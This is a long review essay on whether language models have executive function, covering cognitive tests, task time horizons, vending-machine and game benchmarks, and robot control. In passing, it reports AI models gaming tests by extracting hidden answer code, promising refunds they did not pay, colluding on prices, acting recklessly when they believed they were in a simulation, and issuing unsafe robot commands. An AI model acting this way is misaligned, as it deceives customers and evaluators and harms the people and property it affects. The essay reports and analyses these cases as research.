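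GPT-5.5 did worse when the second change made a group reliable for the first time. Its score fell to 0.14, and it completed 87% of the tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller and faster model, completed only 39% in the same situation.

Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had most recently worked and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose from 0.38 to 0.74. A sentence or two of advice can't replace years of missing experience, so these models must already have been able to switch. GPT-5.5 may have called extra tools because it hadn't been told not to, and calling backups is sensible when tools keep breaking. The advice barely helped Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite or MiMo-V2.5, an open model from Xiaomi, so their failures are more likely to reflect real inflexibility.

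### Reasoning as speech to oneself

A model that reasons in words before answering might be doing something like what Vygotsky's muttering children did, since everything it writes becomes part of its input and can help it follow the rule. Buckner's *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* makes a related but broader proposal, that a language model supply the inner speech of a larger system with separate parts for functions such as memory and perception. One of Buckner's examples is the nursery rhymes that help children tie their shoes by keeping the steps in order and the children's attention on the right loop.

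De Langis and colleagues tested whether reasoning could act as a "central executive", which selects relevant information and directs it towards a goal. They used the flanker test, in which a person responds to the middle letter of a row such as BBCBB and ignores its neighbours. When the neighbours called for the wrong response, Llama 3.1 8B was right 47% of the time, compared with 91% for a version trained to reason. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised its accuracy from 64% to 98.5%. People score about 93–96%.

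People answer in around half a second, while the models often wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens. The models wrote just as much when all the letters called for the same response, so it didn't matter which one was in the middle. One model's response included a discussion of whether "middle" might mean the third letter instead of the exact centre.

The benefit of reasoning mostly disappeared in card sorting. The reasoning version of Llama scored between 14% and 30%, depending on the instructions, and the ordinary version between 28% and 33%. Qwen3-8B with reasoning did better than the older Qwen2-7B under two sets of instructions and worse under a third, but reasoning may not explain the difference because the models are from different generations. The reasoning often failed to finish within 30,000 tokens, and sometimes it did harm. After being told that its last answer was correct, Qwen3-8B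 wrote, "But maybe the rule changed?", although its instructions said to keep the same rule in that situation.

The models in this comparison were small, and developers had trained them to reason about very different problems. In CogBattery, only three of the 54 models reasoned before answering, and only those three distinguished real 2-back matches from near misses better than people did. One of them had 4 billion parameters. The large models that did well on Haznitrama and colleagues' card test could also reason, but the researchers didn't run that test with reasoning turned off.

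Researchers gave models automatic notes on their recent choices and the feedback they received, a bit like a parent talking a child through a task. The notes seemed to help with the hard card images, though the result just missed statistical significance. They had no clear effect on the search for tokens. On a separate multiple-choice test of abstract patterns, four models did better with reasoning turned off.

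So written reasoning can improve control, but not reliably. The comparison with a child's speech is also incomplete, because a network does a limited amount of computation for each token. Writing more therefore gives it more computation as well as a reminder of its goal. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length would help separate these explanations.

Suketu Patel argues that a model that reasons its way through the Stroop test, or writes code to identify the colours, has avoided the test. People can cheat too, for example by blurring their vision so that they can't read the words. The objection is fair if the test is meant to show whether the network can suppress reading directly, but less convincing if it is meant to show whether the whole system can stick to a goal. Someone who keeps biscuits out of the house because they know they would eat them avoids a test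 of willpower, but they are still controlling their behaviour, and quite effectively.

### Whether the scores mean the same thing

Being able to see earlier moves changes which part of a test is hard. The people in Haznitrama and colleagues' study blamed forgetting for their mistakes in the searching game, and they made very few once they could see their earlier moves. Several models had the same kind of record and still did badly. Comparing models with people who have no record therefore makes the models' working memory look better than it is. It is fairer to compare them with people who also have a record, but the study included only 11 such people, all young adults.

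Models may also have been trained on descriptions of the tests. Psychologists have published descriptions of card sorting for decades, including explanations of how the rule changes. Randomly generated cards stop a model from memorizing the answers, but not from using these explanations. Hou and colleagues did not test for this. Familiarity with a test doesn't always produce correct answers. Shown a list of ten conflicting colour words without instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the Stroop test but still got three colours wrong.

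A score can depend heavily on the wording or layout of the prompt. When de Langis and colleagues added headings to the strategy advice for Qwen3-8B, its card-sorting accuracy fell from 53% to 22%. In a test by Hou and colleagues, models placed a high or low bet on each answer, and many apparently chose by the bet's label instead of its size. Most models always bet the same amount, which looked like a failure to base their bets on their confidence. But when the researchers labelled the bets A and B and then swapped the labels, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time.

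Equal scores can come from different processes. Conflict on the Stroop and flanker tests mainly slows people down. A model's response time mostly depends on its hardware and how much it writes, so researchers count errors or measure the probability the model assigns to the correct answer instead. Haznitrama and colleagues also compared which versions of their tests were easiest and hardest for people and for models. The difficulty rankings for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people's about as closely as people's matched each other's. For the other eight models, the rankings showed little agreement with people's, or different versions tended to be hard.

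It is also unclear whether "working memory" and "inhibition" describe real divisions within a model. If they do, a model's score on one working memory test should help predict its score on another. Hou and colleagues tried to predict the scores of unseen model families, first from overall performance alone and then also using psychological groupings of the tests, based on the ability each is meant to measure. Adding these groupings did not reliably improve the predictions, and about 15% of random groupings did at least as well as the psychological ones. This is a reason not to infer a general lack of inhibition from a bad score on one test, though it doesn't show that models lack these abilities.

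### What missing experience would look like

A language model can score low on a test of executive function for many reasons besides a lack of experience in acting. A failure is evidence for that lack of experience only if it has fairly specific features.

The model would first have to pass control versions of the test, to show that it can read the material and understand the instructions. Suketu Patel's rows of X's are a good example of such a control. The failure should appear in several tests that look different but need the same kind of executive control, with both text and images. It should also persist when developers train larger models on more text. Card sorting doesn't meet this last condition well, since the strongest models now do it about as well as people. But those models have had other training too, so their success doesn't show that more text fixed the problem.

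The clearest sign that interactive experience matters would be if practice at acting removed the failure but training on recordings of the same practice did not. Researchers could test this with an experiment like Held and Hein's with kittens. They could train one copy of a pretrained model with reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, and a second copy on complete records of the first copy's actions and their results, including its failures. Both would then take tests of inhibition and flexibility unlike anything in the practice. If only the first copy improved, that would be strong evidence for the role of interactive experience. To show that a physical body matters as well, a third copy would have to practise with a robot and do better than the one that practised in software.

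None of the studies above ran this experiment, but the flanker result is weak evidence that first-hand practice is not necessary. The version of Llama that went from 47% to 91% was trained to copy the written reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, and did not learn to reason through reinforcement learning itself. It became much better at ignoring the distracting letters from text alone, although DeepSeek-R1, which produced that text, had learned by trial and error through reinforcement learning.

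## Language models on long tasks and in unfamiliar environments

Laboratory tests of executive function take minutes, but people at work need the same abilities for hours or weeks, to keep pursuing a goal, notice that a plan is failing and find their way around unfamiliar environments. Language models have become much better at such work since 2025. This improvement is hard to reconcile with the view that control of action has to develop through a body. It is easier to reconcile with Sutton's view, because the models that improved had learned from practice as well as from text.

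### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure, which it calls a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Professionals with about five years' experience attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. For most tasks, METR averages the times of those who succeed.
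2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at any task length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80% chance at a one-hour task and a 20% chance at a 16-hour task. The horizon measures difficulty and not running time, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

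| Model | Estimate published | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The figure for o3 comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). METR published the latest estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

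Recent time-horizon estimates are rough. Ajeya Cotra of METR explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test set had few very long tasks and the model could already do most of them. It solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. The November update added longer tasks, but the human times for them are mostly estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), plausible errors in the human times moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%, so the rate of improvement is more certain than the horizons themselves.

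Cheating has become another source of error. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR counted attempts in which the model exploited faults in the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. A model that does this doesn't lack control, since it has kept to a goal and found an unusual way to reach it. But its goal was to pass the check, which is what reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards, rather than to do what the user wanted.

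METR's original tasks are also much tidier than most jobs, with complete instructions and results that a program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result. In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own research. None of the evaluations was good enough to use, although Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5's were "borderline above the bar", while every model's had been clearly below it a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

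*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside the companies. Faisal reports that models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while estimates based on METR's tasks were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam inferred those longer estimates from the models' scores on other benchmarks, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Some may also come from employees giving the models tasks that nobody could do. But a gap that large probably means that real work requires abilities METR's original tasks don't test.

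### Why longer tasks are harder

There are at least five plausible reasons why a model that can do an hour's work might fail at a day's:

- Long tasks are often vague, so doing them well takes more judgement about what a good result would be.
- Long tasks often need specialist know-how that the model lacks.
- Long tasks take more steps, and each step is another chance for a random slip.
- A long run takes the model into situations unlike those in its training, including a history that contains its own mistakes.
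- Long tasks require managing time and effort, for example by dropping an approach that isn't working.

A lack of practice could explain several of these weaknesses. Long tasks are harder for developers to build and score than short ones, and one attempt at a long task uses as much computing power as many attempts at short ones, so models have probably had less practice with long tasks. This would especially hurt their ability to manage time and cope with their own mistakes. Gaps in specialist know-how, however, might need only more training on text.

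METR's results for GPT-5 are strong evidence that most of its failures come from something about the particular task, such as knowledge or a kind of judgement that it lacks, rather than from random slips. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance of success on every attempt, all six attempts at a task would succeed with probability (½)⁶, or 1.6%, and all six would fail equally rarely. About 97% of the tasks would then have mixed results, instead of about a third.

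For METR's tasks, missing knowledge seems less likely than missing judgement, because models know a great deal about programming and machine learning.

A body helps people keep track of time. Someone who has spent all afternoon on a bug gets hungry and notices that it is getting dark. A model lacks these cues, although developers can easily add a clock to its input. To plan an eight-hour experiment, a model also needs to know how long its own actions take, but its training text mostly records how long things take people. A model that relied on that text would expect a program it can write in ten minutes to take a day. It could learn more accurate estimates by timing itself, which requires interactive experience but no body.

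### Models that copy their own mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a long task that required almost no knowledge or planning. The model received a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn it got one of the words and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 17 and "chair" is −42, the correct totals for the sequence chair, apple, chair are −42, −25 and −67.

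All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error when it had to answer directly.

Small differences in accuracy matter a lot over many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it has an even chance of completing

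H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps without a mistake. This is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a trivial improvement on a short test, but it makes the model useful for jobs ten times as long.

However, the models' accuracy fell as the task went on, even though a step counted as correct if the model added the right number to its own last total, whether or not that total was right. Sinha and colleagues suspected that the models were reacting to their earlier mistakes. To test this, they replaced the models' previous answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. The more errors there were in the history, the worse the models did at turn 100.

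When the history contained no errors, larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100. But even the largest models did worse when the history contained errors.

One might expect this from a system that has learned to continue text. If the first half of a set of accounts is full of arithmetical errors, the second half probably is too, because the same careless person wrote it. A good predictor should therefore predict more errors. But a predictor that has to do the accounts itself can make the mistake Ortega and colleagues described, by treating its own errors as evidence that the bookkeeper is careless. People, by contrast, generally get better at repetitive tasks with practice.

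Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking models without that training to reason step by step or to check their answers did not remove the effect.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have shifted the models away from continuing the text plausibly and toward getting the answer right. Or the models may have ignored the history, since their earlier reasoning was deleted after each turn and their new reasoning did not refer back to their old answers. Deleting the history helped ordinary models too, which supports the second explanation. Ignoring the history is a sensible way to work around earlier mistakes, but it is different from learning to recover from them, and a model can't do it on a task where each result builds on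 earlier work.

Reasoning also increased how many words a model could add up in a single turn. Without it, the large model DeepSeek-V3 could add up no more than six, while DeepSeek-R1, a version trained to reason, managed over 100. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The task is artificial, and success on it doesn't guarantee success at a real job. But the results do show that training can remove a weakness that looked like a natural result of learning from text.

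### Running a shop

*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the company Andon Labs, put models in charge of a simulated vending machine. The task has no final answer that could end it early, so a model has to keep running the business. Each model started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It had to find suppliers, order goods by email, wait for deliveries, restock the machine and set prices. Each step is easy, but the model has to keep doing them all, because a good week does not make up for forgetting to reorder for a month.

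Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its results varied widely, and its worst run lost money. In one run, it treated the business as closed and, when the daily fee was still charged, tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime. Such breakdowns didn't coincide with the model running out of room for its history, so forgetting alone doesn't explain them. They look more like what Sinha and colleagues found, where a mistake enters the history and the model then writes what would plausibly come next.

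Andon Labs later released a harder version that lasts a simulated year. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 in late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026. Both were far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could earn. Opus 4.6 promised customers refunds that it did not pay and arranged with competitors to keep prices up. It was better at sticking to the goal of making money than at rejecting dishonest ways to do so.

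Results also improved at Anthropic's real office shop, where a model had once bought far too many tungsten cubes. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that the shop had mostly stopped losing money with newer models and better tools. It credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as requiring the model to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Human shopkeepers also use checklists to avoid mistakes, but in this case Anthropic's staff, rather than the model, noticed the problem and devised the remedy.

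### Games without instructions

A model running a shop can draw on everything people have written about running shops. The ARC Prize Foundation tries to remove this advantage in ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games released in March 2026 and designed to avoid language and specialist knowledge. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has a few actions, such as moving in four directions or clicking on a square. The player gets no explanation of what the actions do, which object it controls or how to win.

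In one of the public games, the player moves a block around a maze. A symbol appears in the corner of the screen, and a similar one appears on what turns out to be a door. Someone exploring might find that the door won't open, wander onto a square that changes the symbol in the corner, and guess that the two symbols have to match. A bar gets shorter with every move, and the attempt fails if it runs out. The player therefore has to experiment without wasting moves, remember what each experiment showed, and stop pushing at the door while it is locked. Later levels add complications, so a strategy that worked on the first level may not be enough.

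The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve all the benchmark's games when it came out, while the best models scored under 1%. The scoring makes this gap look especially large because each level's score is the number of actions in a human benchmark run divided by the number the model used, squared. If the person took 10 actions and the model took 100, the model scores (10/100)², or 1%. A score near zero can therefore mean either that a model never worked out the game or that it did so but used many more actions than the person.

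The gap closed within eight months. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test software and 100% with software adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). If Astra had completed every level equally efficiently, 70.3% would mean it used about 19% more actions than the human benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard software, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

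The 30 points between Astra's two scores come from the program around the model. At launch, a custom wrapper raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97% on one game, though it made no difference on another. Such help counts against the model if the wrapper tells it how to explore, because an engineer has then done part of the work, but not if the wrapper only preserves the model's notes between moves, which supplies memory that every human player has anyway. But the scores of 70% and 79% with the standard software are far too high to reconcile with the idea that a system must have a body to work out what its actions do.

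The improved scores are easier to reconcile with the idea that a system needs practice. The games used for scoring are private, so models can't have memorized them, but developers could train models on thousands of other puzzles and games that require the same sort of exploration. That training would give models interactive experience, though entirely in software. OpenAI and Anthropic have published too little about their training for outsiders to judge how much of the improvement comes from such practice.

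### Children and models exploring

Gopnik and other psychologists have studied exploration in children with a "blicket detector", a box that lights up when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. Usually a single blicket is enough, but in an unusual version the box lights up only when two blickets are on it together. In 2014, Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and colleagues showed evidence for the unusual rule to four- and five-year-olds and to adults. The children were more willing to apply the rule to a new set of blocks, while the adults tended to keep assuming that one blicket was enough.

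In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), GX-Chen and colleagues gave language models a text version of the blicket task. The models could choose which objects to put on the box before saying which were blickets. They usually worked out the ordinary rule but struggled with the unusual one, even when the evidence for it was just as good. Their pattern of conclusions resembled that of adults rather than children. The models were much less biased when they were made to list possible rules and cross off those the evidence excluded.

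The adults in Lucas's experiment did worse than the four-year-olds, despite having had a childhood and decades of further embodied experience, so the models' failure isn't good evidence that they need a childhood. The adults seem to have learned from experience that most causes work alone, which is generally true. Models probably picked up the same assumption from text that adults wrote. They give too little weight to an unlikely rule here, and more experience of the ordinary world might make them give it even less.

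*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* describes a different test, in which the problem is to draw a circle without a compass. The choices include a ruler, which is associated with compasses but useless here, and a teapot, which has a round base. Children aged three to seven picked the useful object about 85% of the time. GPT-4, the best model, did so about 75% of the time, and older models did much worse. Neither the children nor the models could try anything out, so the test measures how flexibly they think about objects, not how they explore.

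Models trained to reason seem to explore better than other models. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) used a game in which players combine elements, such as water and fire, to discover new ones. Most models discovered fewer elements than people did, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 discovered more. But knowing a lot about what things are made of helps in this game, so o1's success is weaker evidence that it explores well than a good score on ARC-AGI-3 would be.

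### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests models on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as product animations, floor plans and data visualizations. The typical project took the freelancer more than a day, and people judge whether the model's version is at least as good as the freelancer's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), the paper that introduced the test, reports that the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Many of the failures were basic, such as corrupted files or videos that stopped partway through, and an agent could have caught them by opening its own work before submitting it.

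Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 passed on 41.3% of the projects, about twice as many as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. In just over a year, the best result rose from one project in 40 to about two in five. That would still be a poor record for a freelancer, but a system that couldn't pursue a goal for longer than a few minutes would be unlikely to match it.

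The research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the marks and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about equally on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

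Hong describes models that tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt, miss the most important findings and prefer their own output to better work by people. Settling for a first attempt is a failure of executive function, and a model that overrates its own work has no reason to try again. These faults could also come from the wrong kind of practice. On a programming task with tests, a first attempt that passes earns the full reward, so training doesn't reward looking for a more elegant or readable solution.

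### Text, scale or practice

Models without bodies have learned to work for long stretches, change strategy and explore unfamiliar games. Their training included practice in software, and it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from that practice.

Horizons were already growing before developers gave models much practice as agents. The seven-month doubling goes back to 2019, when language models learned almost entirely by predicting text, and for several years most of the improvement came from bigger models and more data. Training bigger models on more text can therefore produce some ability to finish longer tasks. But the horizons in those years were only seconds or minutes, and tasks that short don't require much persistence or recovery from failure.

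Horizons grew faster once reinforcement learning became a large part of training. With a doubling time of seven months, they grow 3.3-fold in a year, and with one of 3.6 months, about tenfold. The timing suggests that practice helped, though developers were also using more computing power and better data. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) noted that the doubling time had been around 135 days so far that year, but that large increases in reinforcement learning had not produced any very large jumps. Some people had expected a horizon of eight hours by then, and GPT-5 reached little more than two. If practice had been all that was missing, adding a lot of it should probably have had a more sudden effect.

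Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. Models are weakest at this kind of work. Much has been written about how to choose research topics and judge philosophical arguments, so if reading were enough to learn this judgement, the gap between checkable and uncheckable work should be smaller. But judgement could also be harder to learn by any method. Human researchers take years to acquire it, and they get feedback just as slowly.

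METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to areas such as self-driving and using a computer through its screen. METR found similar exponential trends there but very different time horizons. This also suggests that competence depends heavily on what a system has been able to learn in each area, rather than on a single capacity for control that a model either has or lacks.

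Sinha and colleagues' results separate the effects of scale and training most clearly. Bigger models handled long histories better, but only those trained to reason were unaffected by earlier mistakes. This fits the theory of imitation, which predicts that a system trained on good examples will perform worst after it has made a mistake. But a model might also acquire this resistance by copying the reasoning of a model that had practised, which is how a version of Llama became resistant to distracting letters.

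Cotra points out that very long projects may not need much more control than those of a few weeks. Several people can't usefully split up the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on all the others, but people already divide a six-month software project into pieces and write down how the pieces fit together. Agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could keep far better records. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because it helps if everyone involved has a sense of the whole project. Still, a model might keep to a goal for months with far less persistence than a person would need, as long as someone or something keeps the notes in order.

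Practice in software can also mislead a model about what the world is like. Anthropic found in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that models which believed they were in a simulation had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and carried on with their tasks recklessly. The belief was reasonable at first, because the testers had told them it was a simulation, but they should have dropped it when the evidence turned against it. Much of a model's practice takes place in environments that developers build for training and then reset, so it may have had little reason to learn the difference between a simulation and the real world. A toddler who knocks a cup off a table can't undo it, and usually learns fairly quickly that it affects other people.

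## Language models directing robots

Robots allow a more direct test of whether agency has to come from a body. If a model trained mainly on text can direct a robot competently, it didn't need a body to learn to plan and correct its mistakes. If training on data from robots makes a model better at planning and self-correction, text probably left out something these abilities need.

### The robot control loop

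Most robots that use a language model divide the work. The model, which can process images as well as text, chooses the next step, and a separate controller turns that step into movements. One reason is speed. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, estimate that controlling a walking robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while language models produce one every 2.5 to 5 seconds.

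*OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how the division of work between a language model and a robot controller arose. In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to break a request into small steps for other software to carry out. In 2023, Google trained a language model further on 130,000 robot demonstrations to make RT-2, which output the gripper's movements directly. Researchers call systems like RT-2 vision-language-action models, and often use one as a controller directed by a larger language model.

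Suppose someone asks a robot with one arm to put the milk back in the fridge.

1. A program sends the model the request, the latest camera images and a list of commands that the controller accepts.
2. The model outputs a command to go to the kitchen counter. The controller steers the robot there, adjusting the wheels many times a second.
3. The next image shows a carton of milk beside a carton of juice, and the model outputs a command to pick up the milk. The controller guides the arm and closes the gripper.
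4. The controller reports that it has finished, but the new image shows an empty gripper and the milk still on the counter. The model has to notice this and try again.
5. Once the robot is holding the milk, it has no free hand to open the fridge. The model has to change its plan, put the milk down, open the door and pick the milk up again.
6. When the milk is in the fridge, the model has to remember that the door is still open.

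If the gripper crushes the carton, the controller is probably at fault. The language model is responsible for detecting the failed grasp, reordering the steps and remembering the door. These tasks require much the same abilities as making pasta sauce with a four-year-old in the kitchen.

A system can learn some of this planning without seeing a kitchen. In 2020, Mohit Shridhar and colleagues introduced ALFWorld, a set of household chores that exists both as a text game and as a simulated house. They trained a system in the text game, where an expert program corrected it in situations its own actions had led to, as in DAgger. They then moved it to the simulated house, where other software described the scene in words and carried out its commands. It failed most of the chores, but in unfamiliar rooms it did better than a version trained only in the simulated house, and its training was about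 seven times as fast. This is evidence that a system can learn to plan without a body, but the text game gave it interactive experience, so it isn't evidence that reading alone is enough.

### Butter-Bench

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested planning almost by itself. Andon Labs, the company behind the simulated vending machine, used a small wheeled robot with a camera and a tray but no arms. The models steered it around an office with commands such as driving a certain distance, going to a point on a map, taking a photo or messaging a user. Each model attempted each task five times. Three people did the same tasks with the same commands through a web interface.

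The table shows the best general model and Gemini ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had tuned for reasoning about the physical world.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini ER 1.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has left their desk | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 20% | 0% | 67% |
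| Reach the kitchen in stages of at most 4 metres | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 27% | 95% |

Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 37% and GPT-5 averaged 30%. None of the six models ever dealt with the user's absence.

Some of the failures look like weak inhibition. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot to its charger six seconds later, before the user had replied. Other failures came from losing track of the robot's position. While looking for the butter, Claude Opus 4.1 turned the robot 45 degrees right and then 90 degrees left twice, and concluded that it was lost. The robot was facing 135 degrees to the left of where it had started, which the model could have worked out from the record of its commands. A person can usually feel which way they have turned without calculating it.

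Sharrock and colleagues conclude that tuning for physical reasoning did not improve performance. But the evidence is weak, because the two Gemini models differed by only four of 30 attempts. Google DeepMind also hasn't said which model it tuned, and the tuned model, Gemini ER 1.5, responds about as quickly as the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini ER 1.5 failed three of its five full deliveries because it asked too many questions, despite instructions not to. If those had succeeded, it would have averaged 37%.

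### Fetching a beach ball

In *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic tested whether its models can program a robot they have not used before. Eight Anthropic researchers, none with much robotics experience, tried to get robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. Four of them, chosen at random, could use Claude. That team completed seven of eight tasks, and the other completed six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball by itself.

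Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated most of the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working almost alone. It took under 10 minutes to do four tasks that had taken the team with Claude 181 minutes and the other team 361. Less than a year earlier, Claude Opus 4.1 had got stuck trying to connect to the robot. Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, so the progress apparently came from more general training.

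Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball but then knocked the ball off course. People using a handheld controller had managed to nudge the ball back after some practice, by watching where it went and adjusting the next push. But the human teams' programs had also failed, even though the people who wrote them had a lifetime of experience pushing objects.

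### Moving the robot directly

Until recently, language models were very bad at directly controlling a robot's movements. In July 2026, Berman and colleagues reported that models choosing each movement of a simulated arm completed at most 5.5% of a set of kitchen tasks.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September, was much better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, gave it camera images and had it choose where to move two robot arms, with only simple software to convert its choices into joint movements. On 42 simulated tasks, its average success rate was 22.5%. The best of 40 systems trained specifically for robots scored 19.3%, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.9% with the same set-up as Astra. Astra succeeded 60% of the time at arranging digits into the largest possible number, where no robot-trained system exceeded 5%. But it built a tower in only 2% of attempts,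 compared with 79% for the best robot-trained system. In one attempt, it knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block.

Astra did far better when it had time to correct its mistakes. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests on the same benchmark in which Astra could study demonstrations beforehand and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. The extra steps roughly tripled its success rate, to 81.9%, because Astra often detected that an action had failed and tried something else. A system that only imitates should do worse after its own mistakes, so this is good evidence that a language model can direct a body flexibly.

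Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real robots after Astra repeatedly issued unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment. Astra is also slow. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by a team at the robotics company Galbot, reports that a 30-second walk by a simulated robot took 250 model calls. Each call took about 40 seconds on average, so the simulation had to pause for a total of nearly three hours.

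It is also uncertain how much of this ability comes from text. In *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), Playground, a company that evaluates robots, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 above every dedicated robot system in its index. Both models are also much better at controlling robots than their coding skill would predict, and Playground suspects that developers have started training them to do it. If so, their success doesn't show what a model can do without physical data. The progress from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.7 is better evidence of that, but only for programming a robot.

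### Moravec's paradox

The easiest tasks for language models are often not the easiest for people. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated humanoid after five practice attempts at each task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano and adding a number on an abacus. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack.

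This is an example of Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers do well at intelligence tests or draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so the brain does both extremely well and without apparent effort. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and it feels difficult because we are not very good at it.

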